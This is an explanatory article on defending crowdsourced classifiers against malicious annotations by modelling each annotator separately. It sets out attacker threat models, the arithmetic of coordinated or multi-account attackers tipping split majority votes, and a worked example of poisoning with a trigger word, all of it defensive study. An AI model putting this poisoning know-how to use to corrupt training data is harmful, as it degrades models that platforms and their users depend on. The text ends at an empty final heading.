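# Modelling individual annotators as a defence against malicious annotations

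## What counts as a malicious annotation, and how does a single gold label let it in?

Modelling individual annotators means training a machine learning model to predict the label each person would give an item, whereas a conventional model learns one answer for everybody. Researchers developed the technique for tasks on which people sincerely disagree, such as deciding whether a post is hate speech. A few have since proposed it as a defence against malicious annotations, which are labels submitted to change or degrade the resulting model rather than to report a judgement. They hope that a hostile person's labels will mostly affect the model's predictions for that person.

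Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. A developer collects items (posts, images, medical scans) and gives annotators instructions and a list of permitted labels to apply. The annotators may be paid crowdworkers, volunteers, or users of a social network who press a "report" button. Because anyone can make mistakes, developers usually ask several annotators to label each item, then merge the answers into one label, called the gold label or ground truth. They treat this label as correct and train the model to reproduce it. The merging step, called aggregation, usually takes the majority vote for categories and the average for numerical ratings.

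*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. If two chose "hate speech" and one chose "offensive", the gold label is "hate speech" and the third opinion is lost. The three annotators were not unanimous on 48.7% of the training posts.

Merging several annotators' labels can improve accuracy. If five annotators each pick the right one of two labels 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. This gain depends on different people making mistakes on different items, which is no longer the case when annotators agree beforehand to give the same wrong answer.

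### Three reasons for the same label

Suppose five annotators must mark a comment under a news story about a refugee shelter as hateful or not hateful. The comment reads, "Send them all back where they came from." Two annotators mark it hateful, as most people in the annotator pool would. The other three mark it not hateful. The first of these has thought about it and considers the comment a harsh opinion on immigration policy but not hateful. The second, who earns a few cents per item, clicks "not hateful" all the way down the page without reading the comment. The third thinks the comment is hateful but marks it not hateful because she wants the platform's future filter to let such comments through.

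The first of the three is a dissenter, the second a spammer and the third a malicious annotator. The dataset records the same label, "not hateful", for all three, and this becomes the gold label by three votes to two, although only the dissenter gave it sincerely.

The definition of malice here turns on motive. It comes from Ferdinan and Kocoń (2023), in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, who call an annotation malicious when no personal value or moral justification lies behind it and the annotator wants to introduce unwanted behaviour into the model, or at least make it perform worse. They draw this line because a hostile label and an unusual but sincere one can both look like statistical outliers. (Whether anyone can recover the motive from the labels alone is a separate and harder question.)

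Other researchers use "malicious" more loosely. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) applies it to a labeler who recognises the correct label and strategically changes it, and also to one who behaves the same way after misunderstanding the task. That is reasonable if the only aim is to recover correct labels, since the damage is the same. The difference matters when studying defences, because a person who misread the instructions has no goal and will not adapt to get around a defence.

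Spammers also aren't trying to influence the model. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes them as annotators who answer randomly and without effort, whereas adversaries answer wrongly on purpose. Researchers disagree about how spammers behave. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers expect random answers and others expect repetitive patterns from people trying to finish fast, while genuine annotators sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons. The team found only two available datasets that suited their study and still contained the answers of known spammers. In one, 19 of 123 annotators (15%) were flagged as spammers, and in the other, 40 of 207 (19%) were. Spam can therefore be common, but these counts don't measure deliberate sabotage.

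### What the attacker can do

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data to corrupt a model. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Slides by Apostol Vassilev on the same subject list the capabilities as control over the training set, control over the model, control over the source code, and the ability to query the system.

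A malicious annotator has a small part of the first capability. She can submit labels for the items she receives, but she cannot rewrite the items, change anybody else's labels, edit the training code or alter the model. The rest of the discussion uses this threat model (the statement of what the attacker can and cannot do). Ferdinan and Kocoń assume even weaker attackers, who know that the labels will train a model but neither know nor care how the model works.

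Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, study a stronger attacker who adds malicious workers to a crowdsourcing system, which they consider more realistic than tampering with normal workers' data. This attacker always knows the aggregation rule and, in the strongest case, every value the honest workers submitted. In a weaker case, the attacker knows only some of those values, perhaps after bribing workers or stealing their credentials. The threat model would include bribing an annotator to give false labels, because the developer still receives only a label, but would exclude altering labels that honest people have already submitted.

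The number of labels one attacker controls also matters. Someone acting alone has one vote per item but may vote on many items. In GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, 82 people made 211,225 annotations of 58,011 texts, so each person labelled about 2,600 texts on average, or more than 4% of the collection. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) note in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that crowdsourcing projects often set no limit on how much one person may label.

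A coordinated group can put several votes on the same item. Ferdinan and Kocoń give the example of users who agree to report posts about a certain person or topic as offensive, whatever the posts contain. One person with many accounts can do the same without persuading anyone else. Counting votes cannot distinguish the two cases, though a defence based on how each account behaves might. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* describes collusion as particularly damaging to merging methods that assume annotators err independently.

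### Counting the votes

If five annotators choose between two answers and two of them are attackers, the three sincere annotators win the majority vote 3–2 when they agree. When the sincere annotators split 2–1, the two attackers side with the one and reverse the result. If three of the five are attackers, they decide the label however the other two vote.

Sincere annotators often leave such an opening. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) collected five judgements on whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. All five annotators agreed on about 43% of the tweets, about 29% split 4–1, and about 28% split 3–2. Suppose attackers replace two of the five annotators at random. Of the ten ways to keep the other three, nine produce a split on a 3–2 tweet and six do so on a 4–1 tweet. The shares in the table come from counts like these.

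| Attackers among five annotators | The attackers decide the gold label when | Share of these tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the four sincere annotators split 2–2 | about 17% |
| 2 | the three sincere annotators split 2–1 | about 43% |
| 3 | always | 100% |

This is a calculation; nobody ran the attack. It probably overstates how exposed ordinary data is, because Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately over-sampled tweets on which automatic classifiers disagreed. But the exposure doesn't depend on careless work. They had already removed careless workers, and when they read the 3–2 tweets, they attributed the disagreement mostly to genuine differences of interpretation.

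The 43% figure also depends on the two attackers always voting against the sincere majority. Real attackers may only want, for instance, to get offensive posts through. Two attackers who answer "not offensive" every time would flip the labels of about 19% of all the tweets, which is 58% of those that the sincere majority would have called offensive.

Attackers also have to be assigned the same item. If they make up 10% of a large pool and the platform assigns items at random, about 8% of items go to two or more attackers, and fewer than 1% go to three or more. At 30% of the pool, the figures are 47% and 16%. Tripling the attackers' share of the pool thus multiplies the number of items they control outright by about nineteen. Attackers with many accounts, or a group that can choose what it labels, would gain control of items faster.

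Smaller panels and tie-breaking rules can make an attack easier. HateXplain has three annotators per post, so a single attacker can decide the label whenever the other two disagree, by siding with one of them. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024) describes about 8,300 Amharic tweets with five annotators each, who were unanimous on 39% of them. When two labels tied at two votes each, the researchers gave "hate" priority. Under that rule, two attackers who answer "hate" would win if the other three annotators split 2–1 between other labels, even though no sincere annotator chose "hate".

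Hostile ratings don't have to reach a threshold to change an average. Each one shifts it, even on items where the honest raters agree. If four people rate a post at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a fifth enters 0, the average falls from 80 to 64. Fang and colleagues point out that simple averaging and majority vote both ignore how reliable each worker is.

A gold label records only the winning class, so the model gives a 3–2 vote the same full weight in training as a 5–0 vote. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the effect of this under sincere disagreement, using posts whose annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive". A model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71 on the posts it got wrong. Training on soft labels, which record a 2–1 split as two thirds against one third, lowered that to 0.65. A model seems likely to be similarly overconfident about votes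 that attackers had tipped, though the study did not test this.

Soft labels also let the attacker in. Suppose three sincere annotators label a post hateful and two attackers label it not hateful. The training target becomes 60% hateful, the same as for a post on which five sincere annotators split three to two. If the developer discards the annotators' identities, the result is a pooled model, which makes the same prediction for an item regardless of the annotator.

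### Noise or perspective

All this counting assumes the traditional view of labels, in which each item has one true label and annotators supply noisy copies of it. On this view, when two annotators disagree about an item, at least one of them has made an error. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) writes the view as p(y_ij | z_i, a_j), the probability that annotator j gives label y_ij to item i, given the item's hidden true label z_i and a description a_j of the annotator's habits, such as how often she mistakes an offensive post for a hateful one.

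The alternative models each label as depending on the item's content x_i and the annotator j, written p(y_ij | x_i, j). It assumes no hidden true label, so two people can label the same item differently without either being wrong.

The right view depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, contrast counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document, which has a right answer, with identifying sexist language, which draws on people's experiences and beliefs. They caution that some disagreement on the second task is still only fatigue or error. Agreement on subjective tasks can be well below perfect. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives a Cohen's kappa of 27% for GoEmotions and 46% for HateXplain, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 100% means perfect agreement.

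Some evidence suggests that carelessness does not fully explain the disagreement on HateXplain. Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their label, and Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlights of pairs who had disagreed on whether a post was "hate speech" or "offensive". In 73.1% of these pairs the highlighted words overlapped substantially, and some pairs had marked identical words. With three annotators per post, they could not entirely rule out noise.

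The second view is called perspectivism. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty as an early challenge to the "one truth" assumption in crowdsourcing. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) developed the challenge into a programme with a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, developers should gather many opinions but may still merge them into one label. In the strong form, they keep the separate labels through training or evaluation.

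Their reasons were fairness and accuracy. They wanted to give minority opinions a voice, to learn from disagreement that others discard, and to build models that cope better with ambiguous cases. None of the six benefits they list concerns attackers. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues say that concern about spam and inattentive or inept work is a major motive for merging labels, and they expect perspectivist methods to find limited use until these methods have another way to maintain data quality. Basile and colleagues' open problems included separating subjectivity from error, inattention and negligence, but not deliberate deception. Ferdinan and Kocoń addressed deliberate deception in 2023, with models that learn a representation of each annotator alongside the text.

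## How can a model learn each annotator's labels separately?

Per-annotator models, such as those of Ferdinan and Kocoń, learn from the raw table of labels, which has a row for each item and a column for each annotator. Most of this table is usually empty. In the Gab Hate Corpus, 18 annotators gave 86,529 labels to 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, filling about 17% of the cells. The filled share is even smaller in GoEmotions.

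Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Xu and Jurgens write the loss for per-annotator models as a sum:

Σ_i Σ_(j in A_i) ℓ(y_ij, p(y | x_i, j))

Here A_i is the set of annotators who labelled item i, and ℓ is the penalty for a poor prediction of annotator j's label y_ij. A missing label adds nothing to the sum, so the model doesn't treat it as "not hateful" or any other label, though it can predict that label after training. The designs below mostly use this loss and differ in how much of the model the annotators share.

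### A separate output for each person

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compared three designs built on BERT, a Google language model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers.

The ensemble design trains a complete model for each annotator, using only that person's labels. For the Gab Hate Corpus, this means training 18 copies of BERT, which share only their starting point. Each model is not trained on posts its annotator did not label.

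The multi-label design uses one copy of BERT for all annotators. A single layer on top converts BERT's 768 output numbers into 18 scores, one per annotator, and a function then turns each score into the probability that the annotator would label the text "hate". The multi-task design also uses one copy of BERT, but gives each annotator a separate output layer, called a head.

In the multi-label and multi-task designs, BERT serves as a shared encoder, which learns from everybody's labels. Suppose Ana labelled a post and Ben did not. Training on Ana's label adjusts the encoder and the weights for her output, but not the weights for Ben's. The predictions for Ben can still change, because they are calculated from what the encoder produces. Predictions for someone who labelled a few hundred posts can therefore benefit from the tens of thousands of labels that other people gave.

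The team scored the models in two ways on the Gab Hate Corpus. They compared each predicted label with the annotator's actual label, and they compared the majority vote of all 18 predicted labels with the actual majority label. Majority voting is only one way to merge the predictions. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. A perfect score is 100.

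| Design | F1, majority label | F1, individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority votes | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The ensemble took almost eight times as long to train as the conventional model and predicted the majority label less well, presumably because each copy of BERT saw so few labels. The multi-task model beat the conventional one by about two points and took 9% longer to train. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues credit the separate output layers for the multi-task model's advantage over the multi-label model. That explanation is not fully convincing. If each output layer is a single linear one, as their description suggests, the two designs can produce the same predictions on a yes-or-no task, so the gap probably comes from a detail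 of training.

Results on GoEmotions were less encouraging. The researchers ran a separate yes-or-no task for each of six emotions, and the multi-task model beat the conventional one on only two. Six annotators had fewer than 100 labels in the training data, and because each emotion is rare, some heads had no positive examples to learn from. After the researchers removed the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, the multi-task model did better than the conventional one on four of the six emotions, though the ranges of scores still overlapped heavily.

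The separate predictions also indicated where annotators disagreed, and were a better guide to this than the conventional model's confidence. When the predicted labels for a post were split, the real annotators had often been split too.

### The annotator as part of the input

Another way to personalise a model is to keep a single output and tell the model whose label to predict. For the User-ID model in Ferdinan and Kocoń's experiments, the developer adds a token to the text to represent the annotator, say annotator 17. The encoder learns a list of numbers for this token just as it does for ordinary words. It interprets each word using the words around it, so the token can change how it interprets the rest of the text. The token's numbers are the only part of the model specific to annotator 17, and all annotators share the rest. If an annotator hasn't labelled a text, the pairing of that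 text with their token doesn't appear in training.

Their second personalised model, HuBi-Medium, borrows from recommender systems, which predict how a user will rate a film from a vector (a list of numbers) for the user and another for the film. Here the text takes the place of the film:

y(t, u) = W_TU( a(W_T x_t) ⊗ a(W_U x_u) ) + Σ_(word in t) b_word

In this formula, x_t is the vector that the encoder produces for text t, and x_u is an annotator embedding, a vector that represents user u's labelling behaviour. This embedding starts out random and improves during training. W_T and W_U are layers that bring the two vectors to the same length, and a is an activation function called softplus, which makes every number positive. The symbol ⊗ stands for the element-wise product, which multiplies each number in the text's vector by the number in the same position in the user's vector. The layer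 W_TU turns the products into a prediction.

A made-up example with two numbers per vector may help. Suppose the first number in a text's vector measures swearing and the second measures sarcasm, and that a certain comment has the values (2, 0.5). Alice, whom swearing bothers, has the vector (1.5, 1), while Bob, who hardly notices it, has (0.1, 1). The products are (3, 0.5) for Alice and (0.2, 0.5) for Bob. If W_TU gives swearing a weight of 0.2 and sarcasm a weight of 0.1 when predicting "negative", the comment scores 0.65 for Alice and 0.09 for Bob. A user's numbers thus work like volume controls on the features of a text. (In a real model the features have no such convenient names.)

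The last term of the formula is the sum of the word biases. Each word in the vocabulary has a learned bias, which the model adds to the prediction whenever the word occurs. If the biases for the comment's words total 0.1, Alice's score rises to 0.75 and Bob's to 0.19. The biases are indexed by word but not by user, so they capture what a word tends to signal for people in general. Because the model learns them from every annotator's labels and uses them in the predictions for every annotator, a hostile annotator's labels can affect other people's predictions through the word biases as well as through the encoder.

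Ferdinan and Kocoń compared both models with a pooled one trained on the same individual labels. The comparison was meant to measure resistance to attack rather than accuracy on ordinary data.

Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, tested a user token, the same idea as User-ID, on seven datasets without attackers. On all seven, it predicted individual labels better than a text-only model, by between 0.4 and 9.0 points of F1, and better than the multi-task design, by between 1.9 and 6.2 points. The researchers had expected the multi-task model to do better because it sets aside more parameters for each person. The comparison between the two designs is not exact, since the multi-task model used BERT and the user-token model used a different encoder. But their multi-task model scored higher than the original had, so it was not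 a poor reimplementation.

However, predicting individual annotators' labels more accurately did not always help to predict the majority label. With a majority vote over each model's predicted labels, the text-only model did best on two of the seven datasets.

### Annotator vectors that can be compared

Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, designed a model called AART for datasets in which most people label only a little. AART gives each annotator a vector of the same length as the text's vector and adds the two together:

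g(x_i, a_j) = e(x_i) + f(a_j)

Here e(x_i) represents the text and f(a_j) the annotator. One output layer, common to everybody, turns the sum into a label.

The loss includes the usual penalty for wrong predictions, counted only for labels that exist. It also includes a penalty on the length of each annotator's vector, which discourages the model from drawing strong conclusions about someone from a handful of labels. If an annotator has given few labels, her vector should stay near zero, and the model's prediction for her should stay close to what it would predict from the text alone.

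The third part, a contrastive loss, compares annotators who labelled the same text. It moves two annotators' vectors closer together if they gave the same label and further apart if they gave different ones. Pairs with no text in common do not contribute to this loss directly.

Adding the vectors keeps the model simple but probably limits what it can learn. If the output layer is a single linear layer, as the description suggests, the annotator's vector shifts the score for "offensive" by the same amount for every text. Such a model can represent a person who is stricter than average, but not one who is strict about insults to her own religion and relaxed about everything else. A multi-task head, User-ID and HuBi-Medium can all represent the second person, because in these models the annotator's effect depends on the text. This limitation matters for detecting attacks, since an attacker may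 label honestly except when a post concerns her target.

The table compares what belongs to one annotator in each design. The counts follow from the published dimensions, for a yes-or-no task.

| Design | What annotators share | What belongs to one annotator | Parameters per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Nothing after the starting point | A complete model | About 110 million |
| Multi-label | Encoder | One output score | 769 |
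| Multi-task | Encoder | An output layer | 1,538 |
| User-ID | Encoder and output layer | A token's vector | 768 |
| HuBi-Medium | Encoder, later layers and word biases | A user vector | 82 |
| AART | Encoder and output layer | An annotator vector | 768 |

Storing each annotator's parameters is rarely a problem, except in the ensemble. Even with 8,000 annotators, the multi-task heads would add only about 12 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. It is harder to get enough labels from each annotator to estimate those parameters well.

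Mokhberian and colleagues showed how this affects the multi-task design. One of their three datasets was Leonardelli and colleagues' collection of tweets, for which 819 annotators gave about 60 labels each on average. When every label counted equally, the multi-task model reached an F1 of 74.2, against 72.0 for a conventional model trained on majority votes. When every annotator counted equally, the multi-task model scored lower, 61.9 against 66.8, because it had learned the prolific annotators well but the occasional ones badly. AART beat both models on both measures, scoring 77.4 and 69.7. On a dataset about irony, AART led by only about a point when every annotator counted equally, and scored slightly below the multi-task model when every label did.

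To examine what the vectors represent, the team also added sixteen artificial annotators to each dataset, eight who always gave the majority label and eight who always gave a different one. After training, the vectors of the two groups formed clearly separate clusters, and the real annotators' vectors separated in a similar way. The vectors therefore capture who habitually disagrees with the majority, but not why, so a sincere dissenter's vector might well end up near a saboteur's.

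Mokhberian and colleagues did not solve the problem of separating noise from natural disagreement, and they warn that a coordinated, ill-intentioned minority could have more influence in their model than in one that follows the most prolific annotators. The same feature that keeps a minority's opinion from being lost would also protect an organised campaign, at least until somebody decides whose predictions to use.

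Other researchers build each annotator's vector directly from her labelling history. In *AnnoBERT*, Yin, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) used a method from recommender systems that finds topics in the texts and estimates how each person responds to each topic. Vectors of ten numbers worked best. They also tried the raw history, with 1 for each post the annotator had marked as hate, −1 for each she had marked as not hate and 0 for each she had not labelled. In that version missing labels do enter the model, as a value halfway between the two answers. Their model used these vectors to predict a merged label, so its scores don't measure how well it could predict one person's labels.

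In a similar approach, Sarumi and colleagues separately averaged the texts an annotator had marked positive and those marked negative, then used the two averages as a starting point for that annotator's vector. This helped when they combined it with a user token on datasets where annotators mostly agreed. In other cases it made little difference or slightly hurt performance.

### When a separate output does not help

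The multi-task design can also fail when every annotator has provided the same number of labels. Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, entered it in the 2023 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a shared task in which research teams build models for the same datasets. In one of the four datasets, ArMIS, the same three people labelled all 943 Arabic tweets for misogyny. They described themselves as a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man. The dataset looked ideal for modelling people separately because the annotators had distinct opinions and no labels were missing.

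It turned out to be one of the model's worst. The model's F1 for the majority label was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.78 for an ordinary BERT model with a single output. It was also slightly worse at predicting how the votes would divide. The single-output model beat it on all four datasets, although the F1 gap was tiny on one.

Vitsakis and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that ArMIS is very small compared with the datasets on which the design first succeeded. The second is that the loss adds up the penalties for all annotators, so their labels can pull the shared encoder in conflicting directions. During training, the total loss barely moved while the losses for individual annotators swung widely. Adding a layer between the encoder and the outputs helped, so the original design may have had too little capacity to separate the three annotators' opinions.

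The shared task scored merged predictions, which might have hidden some success at predicting individual annotators' labels. That is unlikely for ArMIS, because Sarumi and colleagues scored individual labels and their multi-task model got 56.6, five points below a text-only model. But distinct opinions can't fully explain this result. On HS-Brexit, another small dataset from the shared task, six annotators labelled 1,120 tweets and agreed with each other less than the ArMIS annotators did, yet the multi-task model beat the text-only one, 71.7 to 68.6. HS-Brexit has more than twice as many labels in total, which may have given the encoder enough to learn from despite the disagreement.

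### Grouping annotators who agree

If most annotators supply too few labels to be modelled individually, a developer can model groups instead. *Beyond Majority Voting* proposes forming the groups from the labels alone, without information about age, gender or politics. For each pair of annotators, the method calculates how far they agree beyond chance on the items both have labelled, then subtracts this agreement from 1 to get a distance. A standard clustering algorithm then groups annotators who are close together. The number of groups is normally the smallest number of labels that any item has, which is three in most of these datasets.

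A majority vote within each group decides its label for an item. The groups then replace individual annotators in an ensemble, multi-label or multi-task model. In a dataset of Nigerian Pidgin tweets, for example, eleven annotators became three groups. One annotator had labelled 46% of the tweets and another only 4%, so a model of the second annotator alone would have had little training data. Grouping reduced this imbalance, but the smallest group still covered only about a tenth of the training tweets.

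The study used 40 datasets in 18 languages, but grouping changed the set of annotators in only 15 of them. In 13 of these, the best grouped model scored higher than the best individual one, sometimes by less than a point. The reported gains over majority voting are often much larger, but some of the baselines seem faulty. The majority-vote model for Nigerian Pidgin had an F1 of 23.5, averaged over three classes, which is about what a model would score by labelling every tweet negative, because 55% of the tweets are negative. The majority-vote score for Mozambican Portuguese also matches that of a model that always predicts the same label, and the paper reports two very different scores, 51.9 and 21.9, for the same Yorùbá baseline. The comparison with individual models is therefore more informative, and it suggests a modest benefit.

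Grouping separates annotators less, because it merges the labels within each group by vote. Attackers who give the same false labels would probably land in the same group. This would keep their labels out of the other groups but give them control of one of the three outputs. The study didn't examine this possibility.

### People with few labels, or none

To test how many labels a model needs from each person, Sarumi and colleagues trained models on roughly 3,000 artificially reduced versions of their datasets, varying the number of annotators and the number of labels from each. The improvement over a text-only model was most closely linked to the number of labels per annotator, and on most datasets it levelled off after a couple of hundred. Many crowdworkers provide fewer labels than that. On one of the datasets that Mokhberian and colleagues used, the average was 35 per annotator.

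A person who has labelled nothing presents a cold start problem, a term from recommender systems for a new user whose tastes are still unknown. A multi-task model has no head for that person, and an untrained token or vector is only random numbers. HuBi-Medium starts with random vectors and improves them in training, which Ferdinan and Kocoń write overcomes the cold start problem. But they also assume that each user has labelled several texts in the training data, so their solution helps when labels are sparse but not when a person has labelled nothing.

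Most published scores don't test newcomers either. Sarumi and colleagues kept the same annotators in the training and test data. In Leonardelli and colleagues' tweet dataset, which the 2023 shared task also included, 91% of annotators were missing from at least one of the training, development and test sets. Vitsakis and colleagues concluded that modelling individuals in that dataset was unfeasible. A platform that relies on per-annotator models would need another method for new accounts, such as an average over known users. This gap matters for security because an attacker can often open new accounts easily.

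As a fallback, a developer could predict a new annotator's labels from those of people with similar demographics. According to Xu and Jurgens, demographic attributes explain disagreement on some socially charged tasks but not on others, and adding them to a model may improve it little. The survey also cites a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues, in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Such inconsistency limits how reliably any model can predict a person's labels, even when it has many of her earlier labels to learn from.

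### Large language models

Large language models offer two further ways to personalise predictions. The first repeats the User-ID idea on a larger scale. *Personalized Large Language Models* (Woźniak, Koptyra and colleagues, 2024) added a line with the annotator's ID to the prompt and fine-tuned several models on the annotators' labels. For Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, fitted with a classification layer, personalisation raised F1 from 26.8 to 43.9 on GoEmotions and from 23.1 to 52.8 on Unhealthy Conversations, a dataset of online news comments. The team had first removed the least active annotators, leaving 72 of 82 in GoEmotions and 427 of 588 in Unhealthy Conversations, so these gains also apply to people with a fair number of labels.

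The second way needs no training. The developer puts some of the annotator's past labels into the prompt as examples and asks the model to label a new text as that person would. In principle this suits newcomers, because it can start from a single label, but one or two examples gave mixed results. GPT-4 scored about 27 on GoEmotions however many examples it had. On Unhealthy Conversations, it improved from 24.9 without examples to 30.6 with two. Mistral also improved on Unhealthy Conversations but got worse on GoEmotions.

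Even the improvements may not reflect the annotator's perspective, because examples also show a model what kind of answer the task calls for. Woźniak and colleagues didn't report a comparison with another annotator's examples. Newer models with longer prompts might make better use of a person's history, but these results can't establish that.

Prompting isolates annotators more completely than any other design here except the ensemble. No annotator's labels change the model's weights, so a malicious annotator's false labels can affect only the prompts that contain them. Fine-tuning Mistral with an annotator ID was far more accurate than prompting it, but fine-tuning lets every annotator's labels change the shared weights.

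Recent designs try to adapt more of the model to each annotator without training a separate copy for each one. Xu and Jurgens describe a 2025 method by Ignatev and colleagues that replaces stored annotator vectors with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a large model's behaviour. A second network generates each annotator's adapter, which makes the method practical for large numbers of people. Their survey also covers DEM-MoE, a 2026 model that routes predictions through several specialised subnetworks according to the annotators' demographic traits. In both designs, annotators still share the networks that produce their individual predictions.

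## Why should separate modelling limit an attacker's influence?

A false label increases a model's loss, so training adjusts the model to fit the label. A pooled model can do this only by changing its prediction for everybody. A per-annotator model can also change the parameters that belong to the person who gave the label. If changing those parameters is enough to fit the label, predictions for other people stay the same. This is how Ferdinan and Kocoń explain why per-annotator models resist malicious annotations.

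How much of the damage is confined to the attacker's part of the model depends on the model's design and on how much each person has labelled. An example small enough to calculate by hand shows both effects.

### An example with one trigger word

In a hypothetical example, annotators mark texts as negative (1) or not negative (0). Half the texts contain a trigger word, such as a politician's name, which the attackers have chosen as their target. Sincere annotators label every text 0, while attackers label texts containing the trigger word 1 and all others 0. Attackers make up a share m = 0.3 of the annotators, and every annotator labels every text. Training minimises the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between predictions and labels. For any set of labels, the single prediction with the smallest squared error is their average.

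A pooled model predicts from the text alone. On trigger texts, 30% of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0, so it predicts 0.30 for every annotator, including the sincere ones, who all answered 0.

Now suppose the model adds one constant per annotator to a score for the text. When every annotator has labelled every text, the best fit is the text's average label plus the annotator's average label minus the overall average. The average label is m = 0.30 for a trigger text and 0 for a sincere annotator. Only half the texts contain the trigger word, so the overall average is m/2 = 0.15. The model therefore predicts 0.30 + 0 − 0.15 = 0.15 for a sincere annotator on a trigger text.

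The constant halves the attackers' influence on trigger texts, but it does so by lowering all of that person's predictions equally. As a result, the model now predicts −0.15 on texts without the trigger word, where the pooled model was exactly right.

A third model lets annotator and text interact, so each person can have her own response to the trigger word. The model can then fit a sincere annotator's labels exactly and predict 0. User-ID, HuBi-Medium and the multi-task design all allow some interaction of this kind.

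| Model | Sincere, trigger text | Sincere, other text | Attacker, trigger text | Attacker, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| One constant per annotator | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Annotator and text interact | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 0.15 applies to models that output the sum itself. A classifier such as AART also adds an annotator term to a text term, but it converts the result into a probability. It could fit this example, because it can learn to output 1 only when the trigger word and an attacker occur together. It would fail if the two groups disagreed in opposite directions on the two kinds of text, for instance if sincere annotators labelled only the ordinary texts negative and attackers only the trigger texts.

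### When people have labelled only a few texts

In real datasets, no annotator labels every item. Developers can therefore penalise departures from the model's predictions for people in general, as Mokhberian and colleagues do in AART.

To see the effect, hold the pooled prediction for trigger texts at m and let the model add a personal deviation d. A sincere annotator has labelled n trigger texts, all 0. Training chooses d to minimise

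n(m + d)² + λd²

The first term is the squared error on her n labels, and the second is a penalty of strength λ on the deviation. Setting the derivative to zero gives n(m + d) + λd = 0, so d = −nm/(n + λ). Her prediction is then

m + d = mλ/(n + λ)

With λ = 5, she gets 0.15 after 5 labels and 0.03 after 45. The penalty works like five imaginary labels of 0.30 in her history, which her real labels gradually outweigh. A newcomer with no labels gets 0.30, as in the pooled model.

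Only labels on trigger texts count towards n, and real targets are rarely as common as in the example. Suppose the trigger word occurs in 1% of texts. Someone with 2,600 labels, about the average in GoEmotions, will have labelled about 26 trigger texts, and the prediction for her will be about 0.05. Someone with 60 labels, the average in Leonardelli and colleagues' tweet collection, will probably have labelled at most one, so the prediction for her will stay close to 0.30. The number of labels can also vary widely between annotators in the same dataset. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues report a mean of 4,807 labels per annotator in the Gab Hate Corpus, with a standard deviation of 3,185, so the same model could protect one annotator well and another poorly.

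The formula treats each annotator's response to the trigger word as unrelated to anyone else's. A model can do better if it learns the types of annotator and then infers which type a new annotator belongs to. The example has only two types, so a single label of 0 on a trigger text identifies an annotator as sincere, and the model's prediction for her can drop from 0.30 to 0 at once.

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved a general result of this kind for recommender systems. It applies to algorithms they call linear. Such an algorithm builds its picture of users by mixing what it would learn from honest data alone with what it would learn from manipulated data alone, in proportion to the amount of each. For a user who has rated n products,

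distortion ≤ (1/n) ln(1/(1 − r))

where r is the manipulated share of the data. Distortion is the average difference, over those n products, between the predictions with and without the manipulated data. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.) Each rating the user gives makes it clearer that she resembles the honest population, so the manipulated data lose weight in her predictions. The bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate and know every honest rating.

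Yan and Van Roy give the example of a system that would predict 80% of yes-or-no ratings correctly without manipulation. If manipulators supply 10% of the data, the system can still predict 75% correctly, as long as new users rate at least 21 products before they receive recommendations.

Personalisation alone does not guarantee that an attacker's influence is limited. Nearest-neighbour algorithms also make individual predictions, by copying the ratings of similar users. Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which manipulators supply half the data and the error never shrinks, however many items the user rates, because the fake profiles are as similar to her as the honest ones. Yan and Van Roy did not study neural per-annotator models. These models need not be linear in the sense Yan and Van Roy use, so the bound is only suggestive for them.

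### What the protection depends on

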